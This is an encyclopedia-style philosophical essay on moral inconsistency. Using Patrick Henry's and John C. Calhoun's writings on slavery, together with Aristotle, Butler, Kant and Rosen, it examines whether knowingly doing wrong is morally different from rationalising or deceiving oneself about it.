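# Moral inconsistency: whether admitting that one falls short differs morally from rationalising it

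## What moral inconsistency is, and two ways of living with it

Moral inconsistency is a mismatch between a person's moral judgments and their conduct, or between the standards they apply to themselves and to other people. Almost everyone is morally inconsistent to some degree. People who think lying is wrong still lie, and people who think they ought to visit a sick relative stay at home. The topic belongs to ethics and moral psychology, where it overlaps with older discussions of weakness of will, self-deception and hypocrisy. Some people admit that they are doing wrong and carry on, while others persuade themselves that what they do is justified. Philosophers disagree about whether self-justification is worse than admission, partly because they mean different things by "worse".

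### Two slaveholders

Patrick Henry admitted his own inconsistency. Henry, a Virginia lawyer and planter best known for his "Liberty or Death" speech of March 1775, wrote on 18 January 1773 to Robert Pleasants, a Quaker who had sent him a book against the slave trade. In *Patrick Henry to Robert Pleasants* he called slavery an "Abominable Practice", repugnant to humanity and destructive of liberty. He wrote that every thinking, honest man rejected it in theory but few did in practice, and that people might hardly believe he was himself master of slaves "of my own purchase". He said he was drawn along by the "general inconvenience of living without them", but wrote, "I will not, I cannot justify it." However culpable his conduct, he said, he would at least acknowledge that the precepts of virtue were right and lament that he did not follow them.

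This is admitted inconsistency, which means acting against a moral standard while acknowledging, at least to oneself, that the act is wrong and unjustified. Henry cited inconvenience and did not mention the law, which would have been a better excuse. Encyclopedia Virginia's *Robert Pleasants (1723–1801)* explains that in colonial Virginia only the House of Burgesses, the elected assembly, could free slaves, and it did so only for meritorious service or by removing them from the colony.

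John C. Calhoun, a slaveholding senator from South Carolina, took the opposite line sixty-four years later. Northern abolitionists were sending Congress petitions against slavery, and on 6 February 1837 he spoke against receiving them. In *Speech on Abolition Petitions*, he refused to admit "even by implication" that slavery in the South was an evil, and called it "a positive good". He argued that every wealthy society had lived on the labour of one part of its people, that old or sick enslaved workers got kinder care than paupers in European poorhouses, and that slavery spared the South the conflict between labour and capital. A fuller text of the speech, *Remarks of Mr. Calhoun, on the Reception of Abolition Petitions*, adds that the improved condition of the enslaved population and its rapid growth were "conclusive proof" of its general happiness. Calhoun did not want the Senate to examine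 any of these claims, and warned that even the most unquestionable right might become doubtful "if once admitted to be a subject of controversy".

Calhoun seems more consistent than Henry, because his conduct matched his stated judgment and Henry's did not. If that gap were the only thing wrong with Henry's position, Calhoun's would be better, which is hard to believe. So it must also matter how someone closes the gap between judgment and conduct, or why they leave it open.

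Henry's letter also contains the start of an excuse, a few lines from his refusal to make any. He expected that a chance to abolish slavery would come one day. Until then, he wrote, Virginians should hand down to their descendants, along with their slaves, pity for the slaves and an abhorrence of slavery. They should also treat the slaves with "lenity", which he called the "furthest advance we can make toward Justice". That was not true of everyone, since Pleasants went further during the Revolutionary War. He illegally freed a number of people from his father's estate and settled them on his own land, and the local authorities fined him for it.

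Henry's excuse for keeping slaves grew over time. In 1782 Virginia allowed owners to free slaves without government approval, and that November Pleasants recorded a deed freeing 78 people. *Enslaved People of Patrick Henry's Scotchtown* (Downey and Laird, 2022) reports that tax records for the same year show Henry holding 75. In June 1788 he spoke at the Virginia convention against the proposed federal Constitution, partly because Congress might use its defence powers to free every slave in the state. According to the transcript in Teaching American History's *Elliot's Debates*, he still deplored slavery and said it would "rejoice my very soul" to see everyone emancipated. But he argued that "prudence forbids its abolition", since the consequences would be ruinous, and so "we ought to possess them in the manner we inherited them", while softening their treatment. He no longer mentioned the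 slaves he had bought himself. Both descriptions were partly true, since his first slaves came to him as a dowry and as gifts from his father, and he acquired others later. George Wythe, the delegate who opened that day's debate, had freed most of his own remaining slaves the year before, according to Wythepedia's *George Wythe and Slavery*.

Henry also broke up a family, despite having set himself a standard of lenity. He acquired Pedro in the 1750s and made him his coachman, and Pedro raised children while enslaved to the Henrys. In 1786 Henry gave Pedro, then 41, to his daughter's husband as part of her dowry. Two years later Pedro escaped and tried to return to his family, and his new owner advertised for him as a runaway. In 1790 Pleasants founded an abolition society and invited Henry to join, but Henry declined. In his last years Henry held 67 people at Red Hill, his final home, and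 another 45 on other land. His will of 1798 gave his wife twenty people of her choice and divided the rest among his children by her. A codicil of 1799 let her free "one or two" if she wished. According to Downey and Laird, Henry never resolved the contradiction by freeing the people he held.

### Kinds of inconsistency

Henry's inconsistency is the most familiar kind, in which someone acts against their own judgment. For example, a man who thinks it wrong to drive after drinking has three glasses of wine and drives home. The philosopher Benjamin Rossi, in *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency*, calls this normative inconsistency, which means believing or asserting that one ought not to do something and also doing it.

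Judgments can also contradict each other. Suppose a woman believes that nobody may ever break a promise, but also that she did nothing wrong when she broke a promise to help a friend move house. The two beliefs cannot both be true, whatever she does next. Rossi calls this propositional inconsistency.

Other people keep one standard for themselves and another for everybody else. A driver thinks that anyone who texts at the wheel should lose their licence, but regards his own texting as a quick glance at the phone. People who complain of unfairness usually have this double standard in mind, but why it is inconsistent needs explaining. "She did wrong" and "I did not" are claims about different people, so they don't contradict each other.

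The missing piece is a principle of universality. In Rossi's version, if there is a moral truth that forbids one person to do something, there is also one that forbids anyone else to do it in relevantly similar circumstances. He quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick to the same effect: someone who judges an action right for himself implicitly judges it right for any other person whose nature and circumstances do not differ from his own in some important respect. Set out as a rule:

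*If it is wrong for S to do X in circumstances C, then it is wrong for any person R to do X in circumstances relevantly similar to C.*

The driver who condemns a stranger for texting therefore commits himself to condemning anyone who texts in that sort of situation, including himself, since he does it too. The rule covers excuses as well as accusations. Rossi imagines a Philadelphia Eagles fan who wants severe punishment for people who destroyed property during riots in an African-American neighbourhood, but who says that Eagles fans who burn cars and smash windows are only letting off steam. If that excuses the fans, it also excuses the rioters. People can also make exceptions for someone other than themselves. Another of Rossi's characters normally thinks a credible accuser's testimony is enough to establish guilt in a sex crime, but demands corroborating evidence when the accused is her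 son.

Universality alone does not tell the driver which verdict to give up. He can become consistent by condemning himself or by forgiving everyone who texts. The principle also depends heavily on what counts as "relevantly similar". Calhoun held that slavery was good for the enslaved, yet he warned the Senate that emancipation would end with the positions of the races reversed, the former slaves and their northern allies as masters "and we the slaves". He plainly thought this a calamity. His implied defence was that the races differed, intellectually as well as physically, so that what was good for one would not be good for the other. That defence respects the form of the principle, but it fails because the difference he relied on was not real. Someone who wants an exemption can nearly always find some difference to point to, and doing so is one way to rationalise.

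### Weakness of will, rationalisation and self-deception

Weakness of will, or *akrasia*, is acting against one's own judgment about what one should do while still holding that judgment. The judgment need not be moral, so someone who stays up until three knowing they should be asleep is also weak-willed. A person can also admit that an act is morally wrong without being weak-willed, if they calmly decide that on balance they will do it because they would have to give up too much to do right. Henry's letter fits either description. Being "drawn along" sounds like weakness, but he lived for another twenty-six years, and he was carrying out a plan when he allotted enslaved people to his heirs in his will.

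Rationalisation changes the moral judgment instead. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, give the example of Dana. A newspaper seller hands her a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. She notices at once, and her first thought is that she got lucky. She then tells herself that a man who can't count change shouldn't be selling newspapers, that she has been overpaying because a couple of his papers were wet last week, and that everybody keeps the extra anyway. If she had watched someone else pocket the money, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

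On their account, Dana's wish to have the money leads her to favour the conclusion that she may keep it, though the wish gives no reason to think that conclusion true. The wish also leads her to accept weaker arguments than she otherwise would, and the justification she endorses does not mention it. She must also be sincere, at least weakly and for the moment, so she would not be rationalising if she lied to the seller about why the money was hers. Rationalisation is the kind of motivated reasoning, or reasoning steered by what one wants to be true, that ends in a justification.

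Looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion is not in itself a fault. Schwitzgebel and Ellis give the example of a study by an ice cream manufacturers' group, which finds that eating large amounts of ice cream adds three years to life. A reader who assumes the study is bad and looks for the flaw is reasoning backwards from a conclusion, but this is reasonable because the study's sponsor is a good ground for suspicion. Dana's reasoning is faulty because of what guides it.

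They offer two tests for rationalisation. The first is whether Dana would have stayed about as confident without the justifications she gave, either by finding others or by giving up on justification altogether. The second is whether she would have stopped thinking those justifications good enough if she had not wanted the money. Answering yes to both suggests rationalisation, but these are only symptoms, and the definition does not include them. Even a strongly motivated reasoner sometimes gives up a favoured conclusion for lack of any plausible argument, and in that case removing the justifications does change how confident the reasoner is.

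The other test can also fail, because a rationaliser sometimes hits on a good argument, one that would have satisfied her even if she had wanted nothing. If the seller really had short-changed Dana by nineteen dollars the week before, that would be a respectable reason to keep the money. But if she seized on it as she did on the wet newspapers, and would have seized on something else had it not come to mind, she was still rationalising. The word describes how a person came to accept an argument, not how good the argument is. So exposing the motive behind an argument does not refute it, and a rationaliser may turn out to be right, though only by luck.

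The motive is seldom visible in a single case, even to the person concerned, but experimenters can sometimes detect it across a group. Schwitzgebel and Ellis cite a 2002 experiment in which Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner asked people to assess college applicants and then rank the importance of different admissions criteria. Some applicants had high test scores and mediocre school grades, and others the reverse. Participants who had scored high on a measure of racial prejudice tended to rate test scores as more important than grades when a Black applicant had low scores and excellent grades, but put grades first when a Black applicant had high scores and mediocre grades. Each participant could have defended either ranking, so the motive shows only in how the rankings changed with the applicant's record across many people.

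A historical speech allows no such comparison. Henry's argument in 1788, that general emancipation would be ruinous, might have persuaded him even if he had owned nobody. The argument's convenience is suspicious, as is the fact that his opponent Wythe had just freed most of his own slaves, but the transcript supports no more than suspicion. Calhoun told the Senate that slavery, "be it good or bad", was too interwoven with Southern society to destroy. This suggests he would have kept his conclusion even if his claim that slavery was a positive good had collapsed, which is what the first of the two tests is meant to detect. But politicians ordinarily argue this way, with a fallback in case their first argument fails. Calhoun may have been rationalising, but he may instead have believed every word for reasons that seemed good to him, or said what his side needed.

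Self-deception is forming or protecting a false belief because one wants it to be true. Rossi reports a more exact account from the philosopher Al Mele. A person deceives herself when her belief is false, it results from motivated handling of the evidence, the evidence she has points the other way, and she is also wrong about how she came to believe it. Self-deception and rationalisation overlap, but either can occur without the other. Dana could rationalise her way to a true conclusion, which would not be self-deception because the belief is true. A father may refuse to see that his son drinks without ever constructing an argument.

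Rossi's example of a geologist, Polly, shows how hard it can be to tell either of these from an honest change of mind. At a party, Polly says that working for an oil company would be deeply immoral. Her friend mentions a starting salary of $500,000. A few weeks later, Polly has taken a surveying job with BP and explains that the science is less clear than she had thought. Perhaps the salary prompted her to read more widely, the reading changed her mind, and she is acting on her new judgment. Or perhaps she read selectively because she wanted the job, and now believes she weighed the evidence fairly. Someone who heard her at the party could not tell which happened, because she would sincerely give the same explanation in either case.

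Some people neither admit their inconsistency nor rationalise it. In the biblical story, King David takes another man's wife and has the man killed. The prophet Nathan then tells him about a rich man who slaughters a poor man's only lamb, and David is furious with the rich man. On one of Rossi's readings, David has not deceived himself, but nobody dared to challenge him and he never thought about what he had done. Rossi also describes wilful ignorance, in which a person knows that her belief rests on a biased treatment of the evidence and takes care not to disturb it. For example, the mother with the double standard deletes a friend's articles unread because she knows the friend sends only strong arguments. Many real cases are probably more like these than like Henry's or Dana's.

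### What "worse" can mean

Dana keeps the nineteen dollars. In one version she thinks, "this is stealing, and I'm doing it anyway." In the other she persuades herself that keeping the money is acceptable. Asking which version is worse raises at least four separate questions, which can have different answers.

The question may be about blame. A person is blameworthy when they deserve resentment or indignation for what they did, which is a separate matter from whether the act was wrong. Both Danas do the same wrong thing to the same newspaper seller. The Dana who knows it is wrong acts against her conscience, while the Dana who has rationalised it doesn't think she is doing anything wrong as she walks away, though that is partly her own doing.

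A person's character, unlike a single act, covers more than one occasion. Rossi, writing about hypocrisy, distinguishes behaving hypocritically on an occasion from being disposed to do so, and both from being a hypocritical person, whose dispositions come from settled vices. The same distinctions apply here. A single convenient argument shows little about Dana's character. If she produces one every time her interests are at stake, that shows a good deal, and could do so even if none of her acts deserved more blame than the open theft.

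Which Dana is likelier to give the money back next time? The answer is a prediction, so evidence can settle it in principle. A person who admits a fault keeps the standard by which to correct herself, but she may still not change. Henry and Pleasants agreed about slavery in 1773. Pleasants later freed 78 people with one deed, and Henry freed none. Two men are a small sample, but they are enough to show that admission can last for decades without leading to change.

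Finally, each way of living with a fault affects other people. Henry's letter urged a campaigner against slavery to persevere. Calhoun's *Speech on Abolition Petitions* gave slaveholders a doctrine that, according to the speech's editors, came to characterise the moral and political opinion of the next generation of southerners. The people who suffer the wrong also have a stake in whether anyone acknowledges it and to whom, and Henry addressed his admission to Pleasants rather than to Pedro.

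## The view that self-justification is the worse fault

The oldest argument for a moral difference between admission and self-justification is that people who admit a fault can more easily reform. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle compared two people who chase bodily pleasure to excess. The weak-willed person does so despite thinking he shouldn't, while the self-indulgent person does so by choice because he thinks it right. Aristotle thought the self-indulgent person was worse, even if both ate and drank the same amount.

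### Aristotle on regret and cure

In *Lack of self-control and softness*, a chapter of Book VII, Aristotle gave two reasons for thinking self-indulgence worse than a lack of self-control. The first is that a self-indulgent man stands by his choices, so he is unlikely to repent, and Aristotle held that nobody can cure a person who cannot repent. The second is that a self-indulgent man will do shameful things with hardly any desire pushing him. People likewise think worse of a man who hits someone in cold blood than of one who does it in anger, because they wonder what the first would do if he lost his temper.

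In the next chapter, *Lack of self-control compared with virtue and vice*, Aristotle likened vice to dropsy or consumption, which are constant, and weakness of will to epilepsy, which is intermittent. He also wrote that vice is "unconscious of itself", while weakness of will is not. He held that weak-willed people do unjust things without being unjust, because they keep the best thing in them, the principle (often translated "first principle"), by which he meant a correct grasp of what is worth pursuing.

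Aristotle had already set out an argument for the opposite ranking, in *Discussion of puzzles concerning self-control*. Someone who pursues pleasure from conviction looks easier to cure, since a good argument might change his mind. The weak-willed person already believes he should stop but hasn't. Aristotle quoted a proverb about him: "when water chokes, what can one wash it down with?" Patrick Henry was in this position in 1773. Robert Pleasants could not have persuaded him to stop keeping slaves by proving that slavery was wrong, because Henry already agreed.

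Aristotle's answer is that argument can show people how to reach an end but cannot teach them which end to have. He thought that people deciding how to act reason from an end they take to be worth having, just as mathematicians reason from hypotheses that their proofs do not establish. Only virtue, whether natural or acquired by habit, teaches the right end. Critics of a self-indulgent person, who has the wrong end, therefore have nothing to argue from, whereas a weak-willed person already has the right end, which they can appeal to.

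This answers only half of the puzzle. If Aristotle is right about ends, the self-indulgent person loses his supposed advantage, but it doesn't follow that the weak-willed person can be cured, contrary to the proverb. Aristotle called the weak-willed person easily persuaded to change his mind, which is odd because he already believes he should act differently. His regret is a better reason for hope, since it gives him a motive to try something other than argument, such as staying out of taverns or giving a friend his money to look after. There is less reason for hope if he has felt regret for thirty years and tried nothing. Aristotle also seems too pessimistic about argument, since people do sometimes revise their view of what matters when someone shows them where it leads.

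Aristotle's self-indulgent person need not be rationalising. He may think pleasure is the point of life because the people he grew up among thought so, rather than because he wanted it to be true. Dana, who talked herself into keeping the newspaper seller's nineteen dollars, still thinks stealing is wrong and has persuaded herself only that this isn't stealing. A friend could still argue from that principle by asking what she would think of a stranger who did the same. Aristotle's reply to the puzzle therefore doesn't cover her.

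Aristotle's sympathy for the weak-willed does not extend equally to everyone who admits a fault. He had most sympathy for people carried away by passion, and less for those who deliberate, reach the right conclusion and then abandon it, because a weaker passion is enough to defeat them. He also compared weakness of will to epilepsy, which is intermittent, and vice to consumption, which is continuous. Patrick Henry kept slaves every day for decades and wrote about it calmly, which is more like consumption.

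### Butler on self-deceit

Anyone who thinks rationalising a fault is worse than admitting it needs to explain what rationalising does to a person whose principles were sound to begin with. Joseph Butler, an Anglican clergyman, tried to explain this in his sermons at the Rolls Chapel in London. He published fifteen of them in 1726, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Joseph Butler’s Moral Philosophy*.

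Butler, in *Upon Self-Deceit*, started from King David's anger at the rich man in Nathan's parable. David ordered the man to repay the stolen lamb fourfold and sentenced him to death. Almost a year had passed since David's own adultery and murder, and Butler noted that the story records no remorse in that time. David's standards were sound when he applied them to somebody else.

Butler thought this happened to almost everyone in some degree. People rarely examine themselves, and self-love inclines them to assume that all is well. They also attend only to what favours them and miss the most obvious points against them, just as a man with the best eyes in the world sees only where he turns them. More thinking won't help, because they are looking for reasons to justify or excuse the act to themselves, not trying to find out whether it is right.

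The argument that self-deception is worse than ordinary vice is that it corrupts a person's judgment as well as his passions. Butler held that vice in general consists in too much regard for oneself compared with others. Robbers, for example, act out of desire for money rather than love of injustice. An ordinary robber's selfishness affects his passions, but he can still see that robbery is wrong. The self-deceiver is selfish too, but his selfishness "influences the very judgment" he needs to recognise his fault.

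Self-deceit is easiest where duties are vague. Murder and theft have fairly exact definitions, so it is hard to commit either without noticing. But nobody can state exactly how much charity a person owes, or at what point insisting on one's rights becomes oppression, and Butler called such cases "the very province of self-deceit". Henry's standard of "lenity" towards the people he enslaved was just as vague, which left him to decide whether giving Pedro away from his family fell short of it.

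Definite crimes leave less room for self-deception. David could hardly have missed that he had committed adultery and murder, so Butler guessed that he must have deceived himself about the circumstances, though the Bible doesn't record how. Rossi's suggestion that David never thought about what he had done fits the story just as well. Butler's own account allows for this, because he distinguished people who never wonder whether a reproof applies to them from people who have persuaded themselves of their innocence, and only the second group is rationalising.

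Butler also warned critics against condemning a self-deceiver wholesale. A man may be scrupulous about everything except his one great ambition, and onlookers conclude that his scruples are fake. Butler thought they were real but limited. The accusation makes things worse, because the man knows it is partly false and so assumes it is entirely false.

Butler's best example is a man who is running through his fortune and never looks at his accounts. When he is ruined, he says truthfully that he had no idea he owed so much. He avoided the details because he knew his general situation was bad, so nobody accepts this as an excuse. Butler thought people treat their own characters in the same way.

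Butler concluded that self-deceit, far from reducing guilt, is "the greatest of all guilt in proportion to the degree it prevails". The guilt depends on the degree of self-deceit, so he was not committed to the view that a small self-deception is worse than a murder. But he wrote that if people are going to be wicked, they had better be so from the common vicious passions than from this "deep and calm source of delusion". His reason was that conscience guides everything else a person does, so damage to it affects all of their conduct. Self-deceit also prevents correction, because a man who knows he is greedy may take a sermon on greed to heart, while a self-deceiver agrees with every word and thinks it is about other people.

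Butler offered three remedies for self-deceit. The first was to presume oneself guilty of it. Everybody allows for other people's bias when they hear one side of a quarrel, so it would be remarkable if they were free of it themselves, and a person who has never caught himself at it has probably been badly misled. The second was to imagine which fault an enemy would pick to ruin one's reputation, and which people would most readily believe. Nearly anyone can answer at once, and that is the part of their character to examine, though the charge may be false. The third adapted the golden rule to judgment. A person imagines someone else doing what he is doing, then imagines being on the receiving end. Dana's excuses would not survive this if she did it honestly. Butler admitted that people can apply the rule dishonestly too, but he thought that even a poor attempt might show them the truth by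 accident. The imaginary enemy is probably the most useful of the three, because it starts from what other people would believe and so relies less on the person's own faulty judgment.

Another of Butler's sermons, *Upon the Character of Balaam*, is about a prophet who knows from the start that what he wants is wicked. The king of Moab offers Balaam a reward for cursing the Israelites, but God forbids it and Balaam refuses. When the king sends grander envoys with a better offer, Balaam asks them to stay the night while he finds out whether God will change his mind. He never curses Israel without permission, but he advises the king to tempt the Israelites into sin so that God will punish them himself. Balaam will not break the letter of the prohibition, yet his advice defeats its purpose, and Butler judged the advice more wicked than the curse would have been.

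Balaam falls between the two Danas. He knows that harming Israel is wrong, but he can't bear to do it openly, so he looks for a way to do it that he can square with his conscience. Butler called such manoeuvres "half-deceits" and thought them common. Some people treat religious observances as making up for their sins. Others reopen a question whose answer they saw immediately. Butler claimed that in ordinary cases duty is plain at first view, and that "doubt and deliberation is itself dishonesty".

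That describes Balaam well, but it is risky as a rule for anyone else. A planter's son brought up to think slavery natural would see nothing wrong with it at first view, and would need to deliberate to discover that it was wrong. Butler meant the rule only for common cases, but the planter's son would think his own case was common.

### Kant on rationalising

Immanuel Kant is said to have limited himself to one pipe of tobacco a day and then bought pipes with larger and larger bowls. The philosopher Martin Sticker takes the story from a biography of Kant and uses it in *Rationalizing (Vernünfteln)* to introduce *vernünfteln*, Kant's German term for rationalising. Sticker defines it as using one's reason in a way that weakens one's readiness to do right, while still considering oneself committed to morality. Kant's rule about the pipe was a matter of prudence, but in the story he evades it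 much as Balaam evaded God's.

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant traced rationalising to a conflict between duty, which commands without promising anything in return, and people's wishes, which seem reasonable to them and will not go away. The conflict tempts them to argue against the strict laws of duty and adjust them to suit their wishes. *Who Is Rationalising?* (Sticker 2022) reconstructs the process. Someone does what he knows to be wrong, and his conscience troubles him. If he can't bring himself to resolve to do better, he may tell himself that it was only once or that the circumstances were exceptional. He still accepts that he had a duty, but he has begun to doubt its strictness, which is Kant's idea that duty has no exceptions. Later he starts to use the excuse before he acts, when working out what his duty is. By then he has also given up what Kant called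 the purity of duty, because he now lets convenience help decide what counts as right.

In one of Kant's examples, a guilty man comes to think that religious confession excuses what he did. He may go on to think that if the religious authorities can wipe away sin, they must also have a say in what morality commands. He then tries to please them, and may do serious wrong with a clear conscience. An example is Kant's inquisitor, who believes he is required to put people to death for their faith.

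Sticker's account adds to Butler's because the rationaliser it describes has changed the rule itself, and so will misjudge other people's duties as well as his own. David misjudged his own conduct but judged the rich man's correctly. Sticker's account also suggests that admission can be unstable, because a person whose conscience keeps hurting has a reason to look for excuses. If Henry was rationalising when he argued against abolition in 1788, his candour in 1773 had not prevented it.

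Rationalisers still respect morality in a way, as Sticker points out. Somebody who didn't accept its authority would not need an excuse. But rationalising may affect what people want as well as what they believe. Wehofsits argues in *Passions* that, for Kant, rationalising does much to create and entrench the passions whose conflict with duty it is supposed to resolve.

Butler recommended exercises in self-examination, and Kant thought people also needed moral philosophy. As *Kant on Misology and the Natural Dialectic* explains, he believed that ordinary moral reasoning could not protect itself against corruption by rationalising. But philosophers are good at making excuses, and Kant himself suspected colleagues who based morality on happiness of rationalising on behalf of self-love. Sticker objects that they could make the same charge against him. Some theories require people to do whatever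 produces the most good overall, which can demand more sacrifice than Kant did, so their defenders could call Kant's view the convenient one. Sticker finds nothing in Kant that would settle the dispute without first assuming that one of the theories is correct. He proposes looking instead for patterns of plainly bad reasoning across many judgments. So even if rationalising is the worse fault, it is hard to prove that someone is doing it.

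Kant came closest to ranking the two faults in *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793), where he described three degrees of evil. A frail person adopts the right principle but is too weak to follow it. An impure person does his duty but needs some motive besides the moral law. A wicked person puts self-love ahead of the moral law. Kant called the guilt of frailty and impurity unintentional and the guilt of wickedness deliberate, and associated wickedness with a heart that "deceives itself" about its dispositions. Such a person may have an easy conscience merely because his conduct happened to do no harm. Kant called this dishonesty with oneself "the foul taint in our race" and thought it stops the seed of goodness from growing.

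This sounds like Butler's verdict that weakness is the milder fault. But a person who calmly admits a wrong and carries on is not frail in Kant's sense. Kant wrote that to call man evil can mean only that he is conscious of the moral law and has nevertheless made occasional departures from it part of his maxim, the principle he acts on. The Dana who admits that she is stealing fits that description if she means her stealing as a policy. Kant and Aristotle were lenient towards people who try to do right and fail, but Henry, by his own account, was hardly trying.

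### Whether self-deceit makes the act itself worse

Both Danas take the same money, and Butler gave no reason to think that taking it is worse when Dana rationalises it. His main complaint was that self-deception weakens her conscience, so she will do more wrong and notice less of it. Sticker reads Kant similarly, and holds that rationalising is dangerous more for its effect on reasoning and character than for any single wrong it appears to permit.

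A defender of Butler could reply that deceiving oneself is a further wrong, on top of the theft. Butler called self-deceit dishonest and vicious in its own nature. The rationalising Dana would then have done two wrong things and the candid Dana only one. But the candid Dana fully knew she was stealing, which many people would count against her, so adding up the wrongs doesn't settle who is worse.

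It is also unclear who suffers the extra wrong. The philosopher Jordan MacKenzie argues in *Self-Deception as a Moral Failure* that it is the self-deceiver. MacKenzie rejects explanations that appeal to damaged character or bad consequences, and starts from the fact that people deceive themselves because of things they value. Dana cares about being honest, or she wouldn't need a story. The story lets her feel honest while she keeps the money, so she fails to value honesty properly. MacKenzie holds that people owe it to themselves to take their own values seriously. This account has an advantage over Butler's because it can explain what is wrong with a single small self-deception that doesn't affect anyone's character. But it doesn't give the newspaper seller any additional complaint.

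David is a difficult case for Butler's argument, even as a claim about character. Butler called David's self-deceit perhaps the most extreme possible in a single case, but conceded that it showed no sign of having spread to his general character. In the Bible, David confesses as soon as Nathan tells him "Thou art the man." So the self-deceit in Butler's most extreme example left most of a good character intact and ended after one conversation. The argument applies better to people who habitually deceive themselves, especially where their duties are vague and nobody can point to a definite crime.

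### Whether the self-deceiver secretly knows

Butler also has to explain why a person deserves blame for something he sincerely thinks is all right. Some philosophers hold that he doesn't deserve it unless the fault results from something he knew was wrong. Butler replied that the sincerity is never complete, because self-deceivers have, "if not a proper knowledge, yet at least an implicit suspicion" of where their weakness lies.

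The man with the unopened accounts shows why a suspicion might be enough. He doesn't know what he owes, but he knows roughly why he isn't looking, and he could look, so he is answerable for his ignorance. He isn't quite a knowing wrongdoer, because he may suspect that his finances are bad and still not realise, when he borrows money from a friend, that he will never be able to repay it.

Butler offered little evidence that everyone has this suspicion. He first wrote that "perhaps" there is always something of the sort, then a sentence later that none of these people lack it. Earlier in the same sermon, he described people whose hardness of heart and partiality to themselves lead them into plain injustice without, as far as anyone can see, "any real sense at all of it". If such people exist, they are the most corrupt, yet Butler's appeal to suspicion gives the least reason to blame them.

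Kant has a similar problem, because he thought conscience can warn people every time they are about to do wrong. In *When the Reflective Watch-Dog Barks* (2017), Sticker asks how anyone with such a conscience could hide a wrong from himself. He concludes that Kant's picture of conscience as an inner court cannot explain why self-deception is such a widespread threat, and proposes an inner panel instead. In his book on rationalising, Sticker argues that rationalisers can become falsely certain that they are in the right, but never completely certain, and so remain responsible for what they do.

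Butler's two claims are in tension. The more a self-deceiver suspects, the easier it is to blame him, but the less damage his judgment has suffered and the closer he is to someone who does wrong openly. If he suspects nothing, the damage is as bad as Butler feared, but it is harder to say what he is guilty of now. Butler's case is strongest against people like Balaam and the man with the accounts, who know enough to look more closely but take care not to. Someone completely deceived can be to blame only for what he did while he could still see what he was doing, and there may never have been such a time.

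## The view that doing wrong knowingly is worse

People say "he knew it was wrong" to make an offence sound worse. By that standard, Dana deserves more blame if she admits to herself that she is stealing than if she has talked herself into keeping the money, though Butler thought the opposite. Some philosophers go further than the everyday saying and hold that people deserve blame only for acts they knew to be wrong and for whatever follows from those acts. Gideon Rosen gave the best-known argument for this view, called volitionism, in his 2004 article "Skepticism about Moral Responsibility".

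The view that doing wrong knowingly is worse doesn't commit anyone to volitionism. Knowledge could make a wrong worse, as cruelty does, even if ignorant wrongdoers also deserve some blame. But both views draw on the idea that there is a particular guilt in knowingly defying what one takes morality to require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) attributes this idea to the philosophers Michael Zimmerman and Neil Levy. A rationaliser no longer thinks morality requires anything of her here, so she isn't knowingly defying it.

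### The regress argument

Rosen's argument starts from innocent mistakes of fact. Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, gives the example of Anne, who spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee in the belief that it is sugar. If she isn't to blame for that belief, she isn't to blame for poisoning him. Rosen thinks that ignorance of right and wrong excuses people in the same way, a claim he had already defended in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003). FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, sets out the 2004 argument in ten steps. The core of it takes five:

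1. A person who does wrong either knows at the time that, all things considered, she shouldn't, or she acts from ignorance.
2. If she acts from ignorance, she is blameworthy only if she is to blame for being ignorant.
3. She is to blame for being ignorant only if her ignorance comes from an earlier failure to manage her beliefs properly, and she is to blame for that failure.
4. At the time of the earlier failure, she either knew that she was failing or didn't. If she didn't, steps 2 and 3 apply again.
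5. So whenever someone is blameworthy, it is because of something she did, then or earlier, while knowing that she shouldn't.

This is a regress argument, because the search for a person's fault moves back in time until it reaches a wrong they did knowingly. If there is no such wrong, the person is blameless.

Step 3 depends on the view that nobody can decide to believe something at will. Rosen wrote that a belief "simply happens in me or to me". People can control how they form beliefs, for example by asking questions, taking notes or stopping to think, and Rosen requires only ordinary prudence in doing this. *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (Rosen, 1999) describes Ed, who wanders onto private land that has no signs. Ed could have looked up the boundaries at the municipal office before he set out, but walkers have no duty to do that, so he isn't to blame for trespassing.

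Rosen applies the argument to a surgeon who orders type A blood for a patient with type B. Surgeons are supposed to double-check the chart, and she forgot. She didn't know the patient's blood type, so by step 2 she is blameworthy only if that ignorance was her fault. She didn't know because she hadn't checked the chart, but checking never crossed her mind, so she didn't know at the time that she was failing to do something she should. By step 4, the search for a wrong she did knowingly moves back again. Suppose she often forgot charts, knew she ought to ask a colleague to remind her, and was too embarrassed to ask. Then not asking was a wrong she did knowingly, and she is to blame for the transfusion. If she had never forgotten a chart before, there is no such wrong to find, and she is blameless even if the patient dies.

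Most people could accept that verdict on the surgeon, but the same reasoning gives a much more surprising one for Rosen's other main example, an ancient slaveholder. In the 1999 version he is a Sumerian lord who trades in debtors and prisoners of war and separates families when it suits him. Everyone around him thinks it is bad to be a slave, but nobody objects to slavery itself. Nobody has offered him an argument against it, and he may be as thoughtful and conscientious as anyone could expect. What he does is monstrous, but Rosen finds no point at which he knowingly neglected to think about it, and concludes that he isn't to blame. Rosen contrasts him with Thomas Jefferson, who had access to the arguments against slavery. Patrick Henry did too, since Pleasants had sent him a book.

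Rosen says the same about an American father in 1952 who saves for his sons' college education and not for his daughters'. Everyone the father respects takes this for granted, and it would have taken unusual insight to see that it was unfair. Rosen accepts that the father treated his daughters unfairly and ought to apologise later. But he thinks the daughters would then be morally obliged to forgive him, which is harder to accept.

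Zimmerman published a version of the argument in 1997, before Rosen. Both require the wrongdoer to be consciously thinking that the act is wrong. Zimmerman's reason is that a belief someone isn't thinking about plays no part in their reason for acting. He also explains why ignorance is different from other states that people can't help. Mason (2015) reports in *Moral ignorance and blameworthiness* that Zimmerman allows that a man may be to blame for what he does in anger even if he couldn't help being angry. An angry man can still be aware that he shouldn't hit anyone, whereas someone who acts from ignorance that an act is wrong can't be aware that it is wrong.

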